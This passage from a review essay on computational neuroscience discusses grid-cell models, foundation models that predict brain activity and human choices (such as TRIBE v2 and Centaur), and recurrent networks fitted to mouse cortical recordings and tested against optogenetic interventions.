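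Part of the dispute is about presentation. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues report results for different targets, and in the synopsis on the first page they call centre-surround outputs essential. The abstract mentions only "simple biologically plausible constraints", so someone who read only that would probably credit path integration with the whole result. The network did match the brain, but much of the match came from the choice of centre-surround outputs, which had nothing to do with the task.

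Path integration does, however, affect how the lattices are oriented. Without it, networks trained on the same targets develop two groups of lattices rotated by about 30 degrees from each other, unlike those in the brain. Networks that also have to path-integrate develop lattices that all point the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that path integration is not enough to produce grid cells, but Dorrell and Whittington make a good case that it explains why the cells in a module line up.

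### A model built by hand

Ila Fiete, one of the critics, had helped to develop a model with connections chosen by hand instead of learned through training. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) describes a sheet of 128 × 128 neurons. Each neuron inhibits a ring of others around it, and all receive steady excitation. Activity settles into a lattice of bumps. Sliding the whole lattice in any direction gives another stable pattern, and a continuous family of stable patterns like this is called a *continuous attractor*. The network represents the animal's position by how far the lattice has slid.

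To make the bumps move, Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred direction. A north-preferring neuron gets extra input when the animal moves north, and its outgoing connections are centred a few neurons to the north of it on the sheet. When the animal stands still, neurons with opposite preferences push equally hard and the bumps do not move. When the animal moves north, the north-preferring neurons become more active and push the bumps north at a speed proportional to the animal's. Each neuron fires when a bump passes over it, so over a long walk it fires at a lattice of positions in the room.

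Burak and Fiete fed the network a rat's recorded movements. After about 260 metres and 20 minutes, its estimate of the rat's position was off by less than 15 cm, compared with a grid spacing of 48 cm. That version had no noise and joined the opposite edges of the sheet. With realistic noise, networks of this type stayed accurate for 10 to 100 metres. Without joined edges, the bumps of activity rotated or got stuck unless the input faded gradually enough towards the boundary. The hand-built model needed careful tuning too. Sorscher and colleagues also fairly object that it can't explain why the brain uses hexagons, because the modellers chose connections that produce them.

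The model's advantage is that experimenters can check its claims about parts. In a common version, ordinary grid cells excite conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and each conjunctive cell excites grid cells whose lattice is shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. (The fly's compass circuit moves a bump of activity around a ring in a similar way.) Francesca Sargolini and colleagues had reported conjunctive cells in 2006, so their existence was not a new prediction of the 2009 model. The pattern of connections is a better test. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated by Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, match the shifted pattern. A rival model, in which each cell produces its own grid from interfering oscillations, can't explain the conjunctive cells.

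The estimates come from the timing of spikes, which is less direct evidence than tracing synapses, because two cells that share an input can also fire one after the other. The circuit also seems to do more than record where the animal has been. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes direction cells that drive grid cells through the conjunctive cells, producing sweeps in which the position the cells represent runs ahead of the animal, alternately to the left and right. The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* reports that the sweeps follow an internal direction signal, which swings about 30 degrees to either side of the rat's heading. There is thus good evidence that the brain uses shifted connections to move the bump, but weaker evidence that it uses them to add up the animal's actual movements.

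Sorscher and colleagues thought their trained networks had learned the same mechanism as the hand-built model. They found stable patterns of activity that formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, as that model requires and as other researchers have found in real grid cells. A lattice that repeats in two directions naturally gives a torus, because moving far enough in either direction leads back to the same pattern. When they arranged the units on a sheet according to the positions of their lattices, individual units' connections showed very little structure, but the average over all units had a clear centre and surround.

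Later work on similar networks points to a different mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington report that two papers by Vemund Schøyen, Markus Pettersen and colleagues found that units with striped responses seem to do the path integration, and that the networks can track position without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues (2025) explain that such a network splits the problem into two one-dimensional ones, each with its own ring of cells, and then builds grid cells from the results because the training target rewards them. In the hand-built model, removing the grid cells would destroy path integration. The trained networks therefore reproduced the responses of grid cells, and even the torus, but their grid cells did not serve the same function.

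### Combining path integration with other constraints

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains most of the grid code when combined with nonlinear decoding and biological costs. They treat the code as the solution to an optimisation problem. Activity must be nonnegative and limited in total, and the code must distinguish positions well. To represent path integration, they require that

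g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x) for every position x

where g(x) is now the activity of all the cells at position x, and W is a table of weights that depends on the step Δx but not on where the animal is. They then calculated the best code with and without this requirement, when there are too few neurons to give each position its own.

| | Linear decoding | Nonlinear decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
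| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

To recognise position 7 in the corridor example, a decoder has to detect that two particular cells are active together. A weighted sum gives some response whenever either cell is active, so the decoder needs a threshold or some other nonlinear step. Linear objectives also keep rewarding a code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington's objective stops rewarding separation once two positions are distinct enough. The code's limited capacity then goes to the pairs it still confuses, and a code with several modules uses that capacity well.

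This account explains the lattice, the shifted copies and the multiple modules together, and it doesn't need place cells with an inhibitory surround. But it depends on neurons being scarce, because place cells outperform grid cells whenever neurons are plentiful. Support for the explanation of multiple modules is also fairly narrow. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several properly aligned modules emerge as the best solution without being built in. They helped to develop one, and Schaeffer's group developed the other in 2023 using the same nonlinear objective. The 2023 network had no target place cells, but its training combined several other terms, including one that makes distances in neural activity match distances in space. Each of those terms needs the same scrutiny that Schaeffer and colleagues gave the earlier targets.

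Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, are more cautious about the hexagons and regard the mechanism that selects them as an open problem. They argue mathematically that path integration, together with limits on neural activity, leads that activity to lie on a torus. They then constrained a network's activity to a torus and trained the network to preserve local distances. Hexagonal firing appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. Firing was diffuse on a small torus and closer to a square pattern on a large one.

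Dorrell and Whittington list other gaps. Grid cells recorded in three dimensions have scattered fields instead of the regular lattices that most of these theories predict, and no single model explains all the ways grids bend near walls or rewards. It is also unclear what ratio of spacings between modules the theories should explain. The largest gap is that no model derived from a task has yet reproduced the conjunctive cells and their shifted connections, which are the best evidence for how the brain moves the bump. The trained models that produce several modules use a separate table of weights for each movement, so they can't show how neurons represent velocity. Ordinary recurrent networks can, but they use band-like cells and don't easily produce more than one module.

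## Large models trained to predict brain activity and human choices

Researchers trained the networks that developed grid cells on a task, then compared them with the brain. They can also get a close match by training a network on data from the target itself, such as brain recordings or people's choices. Kanwisher and colleagues use networks trained on faces to argue that a brain area responds as it does because of the task it performs. Good predictions from a network trained on the target's own data don't show this, but such a network may predict the target much better. If it predicts well enough, researchers could use it for experiments they could never run on a person.

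Three prominent foundation models of brain activity or human choices appeared in 2025 and 2026, each trained on data pooled from many animals, people or experiments. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models of the brain will keep improving with more brain data, as language models did with more text.

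### Three models and what they predict

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), by Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues, describes a model of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers used calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow more brightly, to record about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. They then trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's behaviour, such as running and eye movements. The network uses the same large core for all the mice, and each neuron has its own small set of weights for combining the core's features. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts, which took far less data than training a new network from scratch. The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training videos, such as moving dots and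 noise patterns. Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, calls it a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex.

The more surprising results concern anatomy, which played no part in training the network. *Why neural foundation models work*, in The Transmitter, reports that a neuron's weights predicted fairly well which visual area it came from and could distinguish among as many as 11 types of excitatory cell. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, add that the model captures information about the neurons' connections and the shapes of their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. So the weights contain more than a record of how each neuron reacted to particular clips. This is weaker evidence about mechanism, because if different types of cell respond to videos differently, any accurate enough summary of a neuron's responses could reveal its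 type, whatever calculation produced the summary. Serre and Pavlick also think that these correspondences do not reveal how the cortex's circuits compute.

Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts the fMRI signal across the human brain from video, sound and text. It feeds these inputs to three networks already trained on other data, and a transformer combines their outputs into the prediction. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. They trained the model on 452 hours of scans from only 25 of those people and kept the other 695 for testing.

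With no further training, TRIBE v2 did best on a dataset of 176 people watching film clips, where its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical participant's own scan had about half that correlation with the average. As in Höfling and colleagues' comparison, this somewhat favours the model because its output lacks noise, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. After further training on at most an hour of a new person's scans, the model was two to four times as accurate as a linear model fitted to that person alone. In one dataset, accuracy kept rising as d'Ascoli and colleagues added hours of scans. Gokce and colleagues similarly found that vision networks' scores rose with more brain data after better training on images had stopped helping.

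Centaur is a model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on transcripts of 160 experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each transcript describes the task in ordinary English and lists what the participant saw and chose, and the model learns to predict the next choice. Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect. For new participants, Centaur averaged 0.44, while cognitive models designed by psychologists for particular kinds of task averaged 0.56. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 64% and 57%.

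Centaur also predicted human choices well when a task had a new cover story or a changed structure. After fine-tuning, its internal activity matched human brain scans more closely, although its training data included no scans.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong information

Language models that have processed only text can predict activity in people's auditory cortex while they listen to speech. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, attributes this to word length. Words with more letters usually have more sounds. The model tracks the letters and the auditory cortex tracks the sounds, so a regression can predict the cortex's activity from the model's. When Toneva's group located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

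Researchers could also expose the problem without examining the model's internals, by choosing words whose number of letters is a poor guide to their number of sounds. "Though" has six letters but only two sounds, while "taxi" has four letters and five sounds. Ordinary stories contain a few of these words, but evidently not enough to break the correlation. Toneva's group recognised the mistake because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar regions, researchers could mistake a similar coincidence for a discovery. The finding doesn't show that language models predict every brain region in this way, and the regions that process meaning need separate tests.

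Critics make a similar complaint about Centaur, which predicts human choices. Serre and Pavlick cite a critique that found Centaur's predictions often differ from what people do in well-known experiments. Jeffrey Bowers, who led the criticism of vision networks, reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Another critique found that Centaur's predictions were sometimes accurate even when it received no information about the task, since it could rely on patterns in the sequence of choices instead.

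A small calculation shows how far such patterns can take a model. Suppose that people choose repeatedly between two options and repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this would average

−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

on Binz and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It would do this without knowing what the options were, what they paid or what the participants were trying to achieve. (The 0.50 isn't comparable with Centaur's 0.44, which is an average over many kinds of task.)

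Serre and Pavlick may go too far in calling Centaur's reliance on these patterns "fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making". People do fall into habits and repeat themselves, so a model that left these patterns out would be missing something true about them. But a program can use a habit to predict choices without containing whatever produces the habit. Centaur may also use the instructions when it has them and rely on the patterns only when it doesn't. To find out, researchers could change the instructions so that people would choose differently, for example by asking them to lose as many points as possible, and then see whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way. If they don't, its accuracy on the original task can't come from understanding what people were asked to do.

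### Whether better prediction leads to mechanism

Serre and Pavlick argue more generally that predictive success doesn't establish a shared mechanism. They note that AI researchers usually ask whether a model has found any process that could have generated its data, while neuroscientists have the harder job of finding the process that did. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions using circles that moved on other circles, but planets don't move that way. Their modern example is the transformer that predicted orbits without finding Newton's gravitational force.

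Serre and Pavlick acknowledge that prediction can lead to structure. Language models learn to represent parts of speech and grammatical relations between words, and these representations affect what the models produce. But they doubt that making models larger will lead them to the brain's mechanisms. More data and computing power reliably improve predictions, but nothing in a network's training reproduces the particular arrangements that brains acquired, along with their abilities, through evolution and development.

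One reply, suggested by Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, is that hard tasks leave few solutions, so predicting thousands of neurons or millions of choices should leave very few. This is a reasonable hope, but it would be stronger if the models predicted nearly everything. TRIBE v2 leaves most of the variation in its scans unexplained, and Toneva's example shows that the most convenient way to predict natural data can be a shortcut. A larger dataset also doesn't necessarily rule out more solutions. If people tend to repeat their earlier choices, for example, the same rule would mostly suffice to predict a million more.

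Serre and Pavlick recommend studying the models' internal workings and using the findings to form hypotheses about the brain. In some language models, for example, researchers can add a fixed list of numbers to the internal activity to change the output in a predictable way. When the input is "good", one list makes the model produce "bad", and another makes it produce the Spanish "bueno". If the brain organises concepts in a similar way, simple arithmetic on recorded neural activity should recover the same relations between words. The hypothesis is useful because this prediction could easily turn out to be false. On this view, a model with the wrong mechanism can still contribute to neuroscience if researchers test the hypotheses they draw from it.

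In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body matters, using a dead trout as its example. In the current behind a rock, swirling water bends the dead fish's body so that it undulates and surges upstream with no help from its brain. A network trained to control swimming could therefore learn to do work that a real fish's body does. Brains also control muscles rather than the positions of knees and elbows, so a model trained on tracked body positions would have the wrong outputs. TRIBE v2 has no body, which d'Ascoli and colleagues list among its limits because the model treats the brain as a passive observer.

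*Why neural foundation models work* considers it possible in principle for a network to learn the body's effects from data, as it learns everything else, but probably intractable in practice, because those effects depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history. The paper is more optimistic about explanation. These models can often transfer what they learn from one animal to another, which suggests that brains share patterns of activity across many neurons. If so, the models could help researchers describe those patterns and compare them between species, or between healthy and diseased brains.

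It is less clear that anyone could turn such a model into an explanation short enough to understand. The same essay describes a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as their empire, and nobody has any use for it. This worry is separate from Serre and Pavlick's, because a model with exactly the right mechanism could still be too complicated to learn from, and a simple model could be wrong. The body also matters more for some questions than for others. A model of how the visual cortex responds to a briefly flashed picture may lose little by leaving out the muscles, but a model of walking would lose a great deal.

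### Experiments on a digital copy

Some defenders of these models would say that this matters less than it seems, because an accurate model is a copy on which anyone can run as many experiments as they like. Meta takes this view in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), which calls the model a digital twin that lets researchers test theories "without requiring human subjects".

d'Ascoli and colleagues tried it on experiments with known results. They gave TRIBE v2 images that appeared for one second, with several seconds between them, and compared its predictions for different kinds of image. The model correctly placed the areas that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. Given sentences and lists of unconnected words, it predicted that the sentences would produce activity more concentrated in the left half of the brain, as they do in people. TRIBE v2 had learned mostly from films,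 stories and short videos, so these are real successes at generalising to artificial experiments.

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on three other classic findings. The first was the map of the visual field in the early visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the view and each half of the brain responds to the opposite side. TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame before predicting brain activity, so Strawa expected this map to be missing, and it was. The model's responses to the two sides differed by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.73 for a control program with a built-in visual map.

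The auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch, and TRIBE v2 lacked that too. Strawa played it tones covering five octaves, but the middle half of the preferred frequencies in its auditory areas spanned only 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in the control program. Making the tones equally loud to a human ear didn't change the result. At the model's resolution, the primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points, which limits how fine a map the test could detect. The missing pitch map has no explanation as obvious as the averaging of the video, but Strawa suggests that the cause may be the training data, which were mostly speech and film sound, or the way the model processes audio.

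The model did very well on motion, however. Strawa compared moving dots with still ones and looked at the 1% of points on the cortex where TRIBE v2 predicted the largest difference. Of these, 22% fell inside MT+, the brain's motion area, which makes up 0.42% of the cortex. Removing the video's silent soundtrack cut the figure to about 11%. The predicted response was still in the right place, but it is odd that removing a silent soundtrack changed it.

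A copy can mislead someone who runs only one version of an experiment. The early visual cortex also has a map of distance from the centre of the view. With rings of the standard size, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of −0.13 with this map. When Strawa used smaller or larger rings, the correlation rose to 0.44 and 0.76. Strawa thinks the model was probably responding to some overall property of the images rather than to position, though the controls didn't identify which property.

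If nobody had discovered the brain's maps for vision and pitch, a scientist who looked for them using TRIBE v2 would quickly and cheaply get the wrong answer. Someone who had read the model's design might doubt the result for vision, but would have little reason to doubt the one for pitch. The model's success with faces and motion couldn't show whether these results were right either. An experiment on a model of the brain therefore yields a prediction, which needs checking in a real brain whenever the answer isn't already known.

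The predictions are still valuable. d'Ascoli and colleagues propose using TRIBE v2 to screen experiments before running them in a scanner. A researcher could try thousands of stimuli on the model, pick the few for which two theories' predictions differ most, and show only those to people. A mistake by the model would then waste some scanner time, but it wouldn't be taken as a fact about the brain, because the findings would come from the scans.

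Changing a model's parts is a riskier way to learn about the system it copies than changing its inputs. Exclusive-or network B would be a perfect digital twin of network A on the four ordinary inputs, but silencing B's hidden units would give misleading results about A's. TRIBE v2 and Centaur have no parts that correspond to particular neurons. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe TRIBE v2 as a platform for "interpreting neural function through intervention", but the experiments they report change the model's inputs, not anything that stands for a part of the brain.

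The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives a medical example of the same gap. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so a program might use the headaches to predict whose symptoms have improved. If a patient then took Tylenol for the headache, the program would wrongly predict that the improvement had gone. This matters for proposals to use foundation models in treatment, for example to choose which neurons to stimulate. Doctors may not need to understand the model, but it must correctly predict what happens when they intervene in the brain, and recordings of undisturbed activity can't guarantee that it will.

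Being able to run any experiment on the copy would also not always be enough to understand it. *Trading places* notes that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 30 units would take about a billion experiments, and each additional unit would double the number. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case, but researchers would still have to work out which experiments to run.

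Toneva proposes a more modest role for these models. Neuroscientists would study pretrained AI models as biologists study mice and fruit flies, which they didn't design to test a theory. They would first find out how the models work and then ask how that relates to the brain. To bring the models closer to the brain, Toneva's group trains them further on brain recordings made during natural activities such as listening to a story. The resulting models predict brain activity for new people and new stories, partly by using features of speech other than word length. Researchers can then look for those features in the auditory cortex.

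The comparison between networks and animals is limited because networks share no ancestry with people. Studying mice is informative about people partly because both species inherited many of the same parts from a common ancestor, so a mechanism found in one has a fair chance of existing in the other. Further training on brain recordings makes a network's activity more like the brain's but doesn't give it the same parts. What researchers find in a network is a hypothesis about the brain until someone tests it there, which they can do in mice by stimulating or silencing neurons.

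## Networks fitted to recordings from mouse cortex

Many neuroscientists build recurrent networks with one unit for each neuron they have recorded, and train them until each unit's activity matches its neuron's. They hope to learn from the trained connections how the real neurons affect one another. Because each unit stands for a particular neuron, a researcher can silence the same cells in the network and in the animal and see whether the results agree. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, ran this test on several kinds of network, each trained only on undisturbed activity.

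### Two circuits with nearly identical activity

Suppose that two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both quiet. One possibility is a feedforward circuit, in which a stimulus activates A and A activates B. Another is a recurrent circuit, in which each area has its own input and whichever becomes active also activates the other. Let p₀ be the probability that the stimulus activates A in the feedforward circuit, and let each input in the recurrent circuit arrive with probability

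p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀)

The recurrent circuit stays quiet only if neither input arrives, which has probability (1 − p₁)² = 1 − p₀. This is the same as in the feedforward circuit, so nobody could tell the circuits apart by recording when the areas are active, however many trials they recorded. Silencing B would distinguish them. If p₀ is 50%, A stays active on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit but on only 29% in the recurrent one, where B can no longer activate it.

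Sourmpis and colleagues then simulated a more realistic version of each circuit, with 250 spiking neurons per area. 80% were excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and the rest were inhibitory neurons, which lower it. The feedforward circuit had no connections from B to A. The researchers tuned the circuits until corresponding neurons had almost the same average activity and both circuits responded to about half of the stimuli. They called a response in area A a hit.

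To disturb the circuits, the researchers imitated *optogenetics*, in which experimenters genetically modify one type of neuron to produce light-sensitive ion channels, so that light makes those neurons fire. Shining light on an area's excitatory neurons activates the area, while shining it on the inhibitory neurons silences the area, because they suppress their neighbours. Silencing area B lowered the hit rate by 3 percentage points in the recurrent circuit and left it unchanged in the feedforward one.

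### A generic network and a constrained one

For each circuit, the researchers recorded all 500 neurons over 2,000 trials and used half the trials for training. They fitted a generic network, in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other, and a constrained network with four features taken from biology. The constrained network's units fired discrete spikes. Each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, a rule known as Dale's law. Inhibitory units connected only to units in their own area, as inhibitory neurons in the cortex mostly do. The training also penalised connections between areas, which are sparser in the brain than connections within an area. The researchers gave neither network any information about whether B connects back to A.

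Training reduced the error in each unit's average activity and in each area's total activity on single trials. The circuits respond at random, so there is no reason for the network's seventh trial to match the seventh recorded one. The program therefore pairs simulated trials with recorded ones in whatever way gives the smallest total difference:

loss = minimum over pairings of Σ (simulated activity − recorded activity)²

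The table shows this loss for area A on new trials, with and without simulated light on area B. Lower is better, and ± marks the 95% confidence interval.

| | Feedforward, no light | Feedforward, light | Recurrent, no light | Recurrent, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained network | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| Generic network | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |
| Constrained, without fixed signs | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
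| Constrained, with inhibition between areas | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
| Constrained, without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |
| Constrained, without single-trial training | 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.44 ± 0.09 |

The generic network fitted undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained network, but its loss under light was more than four times as high. When the researchers silenced B, every trial in the generic network became a hit. Averaged across both circuits and both activating and silencing light, the generic network's predicted change in hit rate was off by 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The generic network's results under light also varied widely between random starts. Degeneracy would produce this variation,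 because the training data leave many connections undetermined and each run settles on different values for them.

The 7-point error is still larger than the 3-point difference that silencing B makes between the two circuits, so the target's wiring could not be inferred from the predicted hit rate. Sourmpis and colleagues also looked for a more direct sign of the wiring, an early rise in A's activity after light on B, which should occur only if B connects to A. Predicting this correctly seemed to require all four constraints, but Sourmpis and colleagues describe the evidence as subtle and probably less reproducible than their main result. They don't think the method can recover individual synapses.

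The constrained network's constraints were also certain to be correct, because the researchers had built the target circuits with the same kind of spiking neuron, the same fixed signs and the same local inhibition. No model of a real brain would have this advantage. The simulation shows that correct constraints help a great deal, but only data from animals can show whether these constraints are correct enough for real cortex.

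### Which constraints mattered

Removing the fixed signs or allowing inhibition between areas made predictions under light much worse, while the loss on undisturbed trials hardly changed. Ordinary activity evidently contained little information about these features of the wiring. They matter under light because the experimenter silences B by using light to stimulate only its inhibitory neurons. If the corresponding units in the network can excite A, a stimulus meant to silence B will activate A directly. Silencing a unit in the exclusive-or networks similarly revealed a difference that did not appear with ordinary inputs.

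Spikes made no significant difference. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that this is because the light covered a whole area for tens of milliseconds, and that spikes may matter for more precise interventions. They also found no significant benefit from the sparsity penalty, but without it the loss on the feedforward circuit rose to 1.37, with a very wide confidence interval. A penalty on connections between areas could well help with a circuit that has none from B to A, but a handful of training runs is too few to tell.

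The network trained without the single-trial term had by far the worst fit to undisturbed trials, yet it predicted the effects of light much better than the generic network did. From these comparisons, Sourmpis and colleagues conclude that a biological constraint helps when it concerns how the intervention acts on the circuit and doesn't make the network too hard to train.

### Predicting the effects of light in mice

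Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues reported the mouse data in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions* (2021). They trained thirsty mice to wait one second after a flick of a whisker, then lick a spout for water when a tone sounded. They recorded neurons in 12 brain areas. In nine mice, they also used light to silence one area at a time during different parts of the task.

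Their results show that activity can be a poor indicator of what an area contributes. Many areas were active during the delay, but in trials where the mouse kept its jaw still, sustained activity remained mainly in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that helps plan licking. The medial prefrontal cortex had little sustained activity during the delay, yet silencing it during that period reduced correct licking more than silencing any other area they tested.

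Sourmpis and colleagues fitted their networks to 1,500 neurons from six areas, excluding the medial prefrontal cortex. Esmaeili and colleagues had recorded only two areas at a time, so each network combined data from many sessions and animals. The researchers inferred whether a neuron was excitatory or inhibitory from the shape of its electrical pulses. They also trained the networks to reproduce the mouse's jaw movements, and a separate program used these movements to determine whether the simulated mouse had licked.

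The generic network again had the lower loss on undisturbed trials, 0.62 compared with 0.76, though the confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers silenced areas in the networks, the generic network's predicted change in lick rate was wrong by 21 percentage points on average and the constrained network's by 16. Fixed signs and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement.

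The 5-point advantage is much smaller than the 41.5 points in the simulation. It was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the test compared three to six training runs of each network. The test shows that the advantage probably didn't come from lucky random starts, but not that it would hold for other mice or tasks. The researchers didn't train the networks on disturbed trials, but they set the strength of the simulated light to the value that best reproduced the mice's lick rates, so the predictions weren't completely independent of those trials.

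Sourmpis and colleagues had no neural recordings from the sessions with light that they used, so they could compare only behaviour. A network could therefore predict the right lick rate while its neurons responded wrongly. One reviewer suggested that training on some disturbed trials would improve the predictions. The researchers agreed, but replied that they had too few such trials and that leaving them out of training was the only way to test whether the constraints helped a network generalise.

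The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing the primary whisker sensory area, the anterior lateral motor cortex and the area that controls the tongue and jaw. It underestimated the effects of silencing the secondary whisker sensory area and both whisker motor areas. Esmaeili and colleagues think that the whisker signal travels from the primary to the secondary sensory area, then through the secondary whisker motor area to the anterior lateral motor cortex. If they are right, the network underestimated the effects of silencing the two intermediate areas on this route, but not the two at its ends. One possible reason is that every unit in the network could receive the whisker input directly, which would let the signal bypass the intermediate areas.

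A network that predicted interventions well enough could help experimenters choose them. If Y is the amount of jaw movement and Δuᵢ is a small extra current into neuron i, then

ΔY ≈ Σ (dY/duᵢ) · Δuᵢ

Measuring these derivatives in a mouse would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons at each moment, but a computer can quickly calculate them for a fitted network. Sourmpis and colleagues used them to pick 20 neurons whose stimulation strongly increased or reduced jaw movement in a simulated mouse. The simulated mouse was itself one of their fitted networks, so the method remains untested in animals.

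### Recording only some of the neurons

In the simulated experiment, the researchers recorded every neuron in the circuit. Real recordings cover a tiny fraction of the neurons in most cortical circuits, which causes a different problem. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem with two simulated circuits that add up an input over time and remember the total. One is a *line attractor*, a continuous attractor whose stable states form a line. Its neurons excite one another just strongly enough to keep their activity at any level it reaches. The other is a feedforward chain, which maintains a signal by passing it from one stage to the next.

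Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors. Neuroscientists sometimes measure how close a system is to a line attractor with the score log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the times that the two slowest patterns of activity take to fade, and they count a score above 1 as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, although the chain itself has no such pattern.

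The error arises because a small model cannot contain a long chain. A chain's memory lasts roughly the duration of one stage's activity times the number of stages. If each stage holds a signal for 10 milliseconds, 100 stages can hold it for about a second, but five can hold it for only 50 milliseconds. A model with five variables has to get its long memory from feedback instead. If a pattern of activity would fade over a time τ without feedback, exciting itself with strength λ makes it fade over τ/(1 − λ), so a strength of 0.99 stretches 10 milliseconds to a second.

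Qian and colleagues also worked out mathematically what happens when a network is fitted to recordings from a short stretch of a very long chain of neurons driven by random noise. The fitted network reproduces the connections within that stretch correctly, but adds a connection of strength 1 from one neuron to itself. That neuron's real input comes from the unrecorded part of the chain, which the fitted network lacks, so feedback replaces the missing input.

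The same method does find the connections of a noise-driven linear circuit, given long enough recordings of all its neurons. It also detects a true line attractor from recordings of 5% of the neurons, so failing to find one in a fitted model would be fairly good evidence against one in the brain. Finding one is weak evidence for it, since a chain can produce the same result.

Qian and colleagues also found this problem when they tried four fitting methods on non-linear circuits. All four produced stable states or rhythms that the target lacked, and adding units to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't help. The common practice of choosing the smallest model that captures most of the variation probably makes the problem worse, because small models depend on feedback for long memories.

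Experimenters have begun to test line attractors by intervening in neural activity. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did this in the mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain where earlier modelling had found a line attractor related to aggression. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes an experiment in female mice in which researchers used light to briefly silence some neurons in the hypothalamus while recording others. The activity left the line during the silencing and then returned to the nearest stable point, as predicted by a model fitted only to undisturbed activity. Fitted models can therefore pass such tests, though Qian and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how precisely an experimenter must target the neurons to distinguish a line attractor from a chain.

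### What interventions add

According to *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), current methods for modelling neural activity are "fundamentally observational" and struggle to predict responses to perturbations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains that interventions help by breaking the natural correlations between neurons. In the simulated circuits, for example, A and B were always active together until someone silenced B.

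In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) prove how much interventions can add in a broad class of models that explain recordings with a few hidden variables that change over time. Under the theorem's conditions, undisturbed recordings determine the hidden variables up to an affine mapping, so each variable in the fitted model may be a blend of several true ones. Yamins and Nayebi's weak alignment allows the same kind of blending. Interventions rule it out if experimenters can set some variables directly, cutting them off from their usual causes, and if for every pair of variables at least one intervention affects only one of the two. Each variable in the fitted model must then be a rescaled and shifted copy of a true one.

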